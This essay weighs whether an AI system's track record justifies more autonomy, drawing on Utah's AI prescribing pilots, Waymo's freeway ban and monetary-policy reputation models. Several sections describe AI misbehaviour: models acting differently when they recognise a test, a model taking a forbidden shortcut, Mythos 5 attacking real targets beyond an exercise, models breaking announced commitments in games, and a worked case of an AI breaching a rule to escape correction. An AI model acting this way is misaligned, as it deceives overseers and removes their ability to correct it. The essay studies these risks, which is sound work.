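Utah has approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot loosens supervision in stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

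The stages change how closely physicians check the system, but not what it may prescribe. It can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

Under the 3/n bound, the error rate would be below about 3 percent after 100 patients without a serious error, and below 0.6 percent after 500. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, but it would be far too little for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand if the system chose wrongly.

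Another Utah pilot, whose pass marks are public, uses an AI system from a company called Legion to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. To meet the Utah Department of Commerce's requirements, the system must agree with physicians in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If it only just passed, there would be four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With 95 percent confidence, its true rate of disagreement would then be below 3.6 percent based on the first stage and below 1.6 percent based on the second.

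Most disagreements with a physician probably harm nobody. But a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 29 percent chance of not appearing in the 1,250 cases. The pass marks can catch common errors, but fixed exclusions have to deal with rare and dangerous ones. Legion's system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must hand the case to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

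In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend a third pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews common prescriptions. The state refused, arguing that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the state receives detailed monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The power to change or cancel the pilot matters as much as the phases do, because a record can justify giving a system more freedom only if someone can withdraw that freedom when the record worsens.

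### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a much longer record. The company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 (reported in Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles and found that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (reported in TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

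On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Regulators had restricted the company after similar incidents in May. Waymo made changes and began restoring freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

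The safety record and the ban are consistent. Cars with a good average over 270 million miles can still handle an uncommon situation badly, and a count of injuries doesn't include a car that enters a closed road without hitting anyone. Waymo says none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury. The state was judging a narrower record, in which the same fault had returned after an attempted repair. It also restricted only the part of the service where the fault occurred, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

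Even on city streets, Waymo's safety record varies from place to place. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the insurance institute found crash rates 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. People in a new city can't tell in advance which figure will apply to them.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so the technology on the road may differ from the technology that produced the record. If one version of the software drives 10 million miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts its rate below one per 3.3 million miles, based on that version's record alone. Earlier versions' records can tighten the estimate only to the extent that the new version resembles them. In Phelan's model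 of governments, a hidden change of type similarly limits trust. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because Waymo knows when it changes its software and can tell regulators.

### When a model recognises a test

A record from tests is useful only if the system would behave the same way outside them. The AI company Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for cases where its models treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to a summary of the company's figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising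 tests to nearly matching American ones within months.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks them to act consistently whether or not they think they are being observed.

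A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment, and calls the result very tentative. The extra line may also have worked partly by reminding the model what the user wanted.

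Suppose, though, that an untrustworthy system misbehaves at these rates and a trustworthy one never does. Twenty clean runs would then raise a tester's belief that the system is trustworthy from 0.10 to above 0.99 without the line, but only to 0.32 with it. A tester who didn't know that the system had recognised the test would use the wrong rate and be far too confident.

Bad behaviour in tests is still informative. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute then replicated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation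 of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

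Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would produce good behavior in tests, so more good results from the same kind of test can't show which is right. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, which would make future track records less informative too.

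### Does an AI system have a future to lose?

So far this section has treated the track record only as evidence. The threat of losing its reputation can deter a system only if the system cares about what happens after a breach, as Barro and Gordon's policymaker does. It is unclear whether an AI model does, and what follows extends their reasoning to AI models by inference.

Developers often replace a model within months. If a model cares only about its current task, its discount factor is zero, so a threat to withdraw trust next month has no effect on it. If its successors would share its aims, it may care about their freedom to act, much as a policymaker may care about a like-minded successor. Assuming either case requires evidence about the particular model.

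Retraining an AI model differs from any punishment in the monetary models. A public that distrusts a central banker can change its own expectations but not the banker's preferences, whereas a developer can try to change the AI model's preferences. This is a great advantage because a successful correction removes the problem that reputation was supposed to contain. But the retrained model is no longer quite the one that committed the breach, so its record from before the change describes a different system.

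A developer may run thousands of copies of a model and withdraw them all after one misbehaves. If each copy cares only about its own task, it has no reason to protect the others' standing. Copies that share an aim may behave more like a lasting institution, and a single breach could put much at risk for all of them.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems for computer networks assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code or agents that change over time. The change can be substantial, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations.

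### Language models in repeated games

Experiments can show whether repetition affects what models do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

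Repetition reduced broken announcements in some cases. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. When all five players were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent in every round. In another game, where everybody loses unless one player volunteers to make a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements at first and more than 30 percent by the fifth round.

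The same model could be reliable in one game and unreliable in another. Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 percent in another, while Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10 and 99 percent, depending on the game. Breaking an announcement wasn't always harmful. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are of limited interest, but the variation between games is a reason not to treat a good record on one kind of task as a general trait.

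Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with forms of binding. Six language models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, although all do better if they cooperate. Without any remedy, the models exploited one another throughout. The experimenters then tried four remedies:

- repeated play with the same partners
- changing partners who could see each other's past conduct
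- a mediator to whom players could hand their decision
- contracts that attached payments to actions

In theory, all four can sustain cooperation among rational players. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 now but can lose 1 in every later round, so cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one half. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation from repetition fell drastically when partners varied.

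This resembles the water experiment with students, in which commitment did much better than repeated play. The mediator is also a form of delegation, since its full plan is public and players know in advance how it will act. Both parallels are inferences. As in the laboratory, every contract was perfectly binding, because the game carried it out automatically. A real contract between AI agents would need somebody to enforce it.

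### Agents that can abandon their names

Some AI agents already sell services and collect ratings. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when such an agent would rather keep its reputation than steal from its customers. Their agent earns a fee on the money customers entrust to it. At any time it can steal part of that money and start again, either under a new name or under the old one with a worse rating.

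Suppose the agent earns a 5 percent fee on the money it is entrusted with, could steal 60 percent of that money, and would have to pay 100 to start again. If customers entrust it with 100 at a time, theft brings in 60, which is less than the cost of starting again. If they entrust it with 1,000, theft brings in 500 after that cost, which is 450 more than the 50 it would earn honestly. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more to lose, but it also increases the amount it can steal. In the inflation models, by contrast, the temptation doesn't grow with the length of a good record.

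The prospect of losing future fees deters the theft only if the agent would take long enough to recover its business. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, losing the fee of 50 forever would cost the agent 950, which is more than enough to deter it. If the agent could win back all its old business under a new name after five periods, it would lose only about 215. It would have to earn nothing for thirteen periods before honesty became more profitable than theft.

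An agent that keeps its old name may suffer even less. In a system that averages ratings and gives the latest one a weight of 0.1, a theft lowers a perfect score of 1 only to 0.9. Gatta and colleagues therefore stress the need to tie serious misconduct firmly to the name of the agent that committed it.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In their example, a deposit of 45 percent of the money entrusted would remove all the immediate gain from theft. But the deposit ties up the agent's capital, which makes honest work less profitable and can reduce the agent's effort. Like the cost of repealing a law in Rogoff's 1986 model, the deposit adds a direct penalty to the loss of trust. This comparison is an inference, since Gatta and colleagues build on research about sellers and online marketplaces.

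Ratings may be worthless because they can be easy to fake. A registry called ERC-8004 has let agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public transaction network, collect feedback since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues showing that this feedback rarely comes with evidence that a transaction took place. A single fake top rating, which costs about five cents to submit on Ethereum, can lift the median agent's score above 90.

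*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a better system for software work, in which ratings depend on the kind of task and how well the results were verified. Such ratings would suit models whose conduct varies as much as it did in Shi and colleagues' games. The proposal leaves open how an agent without a record gets its first work, and how to deal with agents that adapt to the system.

### The developer as the long-run player

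Even if a model has no stake in the future, its developer does, because the developer's name outlasts its models, much as the firm's name outlasted its owners in Kreps's account. The developer hopes to sell its next model to the same customers and will need permission from the same regulators. Customers can also sue it. Utah's agreement with Legion suspends certain licensing penalties but leaves the company liable if a patient is harmed.

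How developers respond to a failure is some evidence that this matters to them. Anthropic published its own account of the Mythos 5 incident, but AISI had already made the incident public in August, so silence would have concealed little. Waymo's response cost it more, because it also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order didn't apply. A company that cared only about this month's fares would probably have kept offering those rides, though Waymo may also have wanted to forestall other regulators.

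The developer's incentives don't guarantee that the model will behave well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet ensure that their systems always act as intended. A central bank that wants low inflation mostly knows how to get it, but an AI company can train, test and monitor a model and still be wrong about whether it is harmless. Outsiders who see a breach therefore can't easily tell whether the company was careless or unlucky, the same difficulty Canzoneri found with inflation.

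The threat of lost business is also limited by what the business is worth. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, even if its system does $100 billion of damage. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or that fears a rival will take the market within a year, will give little weight to its later reputation. In Barro and Gordon's terms, it has a low discount factor.

Concern for reputation can also do harm, as when the honest mechanic avoided necessary engine replacements. A developer might make a medical system refer nearly everyone to a doctor because a visible error would hurt the developer's reputation more than many unnecessary referrals would. This example is an inference, but *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on people who delegate to AI, cites the research on bad reputations and Cripps and colleagues' work on reputations that fade.

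### When one breach would end all punishment

In the monetary models, a policymaker who breaks a promise still faces the public's distrust afterwards. A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to break a rule in a way that prevents anyone from correcting it. The following calculation is an inference that extends Barro and Gordon's reasoning to that case.

Suppose an AI system gains 50 immediately by breaking a rule. In every later period, it loses 50 if people can still correct it and gains 50 if they can't. The system keeps to the rule only if the probability that people can't correct it after a breach is at most 1 − 1/(2q), where q is its discount factor.

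| Discount factor q | Highest chance of escaping correction at which the system keeps to the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 49% |

Patience helps when escape is unlikely, as it is in the monetary models. But if the chance of escape is above one half, no degree of patience is enough to prevent a breach. A more patient system then has more to gain from the breach, so the usual advice to find a player who cares about the future backfires. A long record also gives little assurance, because the system may never have had such an opportunity before.

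The developer's incentives weaken in the same situation. It would lose a great deal if its system did irreversible harm, but the loss would come too late to prevent the harm or correct the system.

### The case for extending autonomy

Anthropic states in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. One argument for such a policy is that restricting AI systems can also harm people. At the rates in the insurance institute's study, human drivers would have had about 139 more crashes than Waymo's cars over the same 50 million miles. Utah's government estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, and a safe system for routine renewals would free clinicians to see some of them.

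A permanent restriction also keeps people from learning whether they still need it. While a physician approves every prescription, Utah can learn how often the system and the physician agree, but not how well the system does when no one checks its prescriptions first. The second stage of the Nolla pilot provides that information, while a daily review limits the harm. Each stage exposes a few hundred people to a risk that the previous stage has reduced.

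The prospect of more freedom can also improve a developer's incentives. If regulators will never relax a limit, a company gains nothing from them by exceeding the minimum standard. If they relax it in stages and can reverse the decision, the company can earn more freedom and then risks losing it. The people who write fixed rules also can't foresee every case, a weakness that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences saw in monetary rules. An AI system that must stop whenever its rules don't cover a situation will sometimes stop when a patient needs help.

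Xandri's model of reform is the closest monetary parallel to staged autonomy, though the comparison is an inference. His policymaker starts under a strict constraint and gains discretion by giving up something that the bad type would have kept. A record of five hundred easy tasks doesn't meet that standard. A more convincing record would include occasions when an untrustworthy system would have gained a lot by misbehaving and had no reason to suspect a test. Regulators who want to extend autonomy based on a system's record should therefore ask what it could have gained by misbehaving, as well as how many tasks it has finished.

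### The case for standing limits

A limit works on both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, so people don't have to know which kind they have. This matters most when one act could do far more harm than good. Suppose an untrustworthy system would certainly misuse a new power. If the probability that the system is trustworthy is 0.94, granting the power makes sense only if the possible harm is less than about 16 times the benefit. If the probability is 0.15, the harm must be less than a fifth of the benefit. If an untrustworthy system would behave perfectly until it had the power, the probability stays at 0.10 no matter how many tasks the system completes cleanly.

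Removing a limit too early can also be harder to correct than keeping it too long. If people keep a limit too long, they lose the benefits only until they lift it. If they remove it too early, they may be able to restore it, as California did with Waymo's freeway permit, but only if the harm is reversible and the system still accepts correction. Waiting is therefore worth more where a failure would be permanent, even for someone who thinks the system is probably safe.

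Simple limits are easier to check than general good conduct. Anyone can see whether Nolla's system has prescribed a drug that isn't on its list, but only a physician can judge whether it has prescribed wisely. Barro preferred simple monetary rules for much the same reason. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician whom Sunil quotes on an earlier Utah pilot, thinks the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't necessarily oppose this, but they want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A doctor's licence also combines a record with limits, since years of supervised practice don't entitle a dermatologist to perform heart surgery.

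An AI system that can commit itself irrevocably could make threats that nobody can talk it out of. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such commitments could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion. Limits that people impose and can lift carry less of this danger. It also isn't always possible to verify that a system has bound itself. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses agents that commit to a program that others can read, and notes that someone may change the code after the inspection.

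Standing limits are also subject to time inconsistency. A company may promise today never to give its systems a certain power. After years without an incident, the power will look more valuable and the danger more remote, and the company will be tempted to lift the limit even if the record contains no evidence about that power. McCallum's objection to central bank independence can be extended to this case, because a limit that the company can remove still depends on the company's promise not to remove it.

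It therefore matters who can change the limit. Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude must never do and urges great caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people couldn't take back, but Anthropic can revise the document. California's freeway restriction is harder for Waymo to remove, because the company must first satisfy the state that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Utah can loosen its own rules for Nolla but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needed federal review before it treated anyone.
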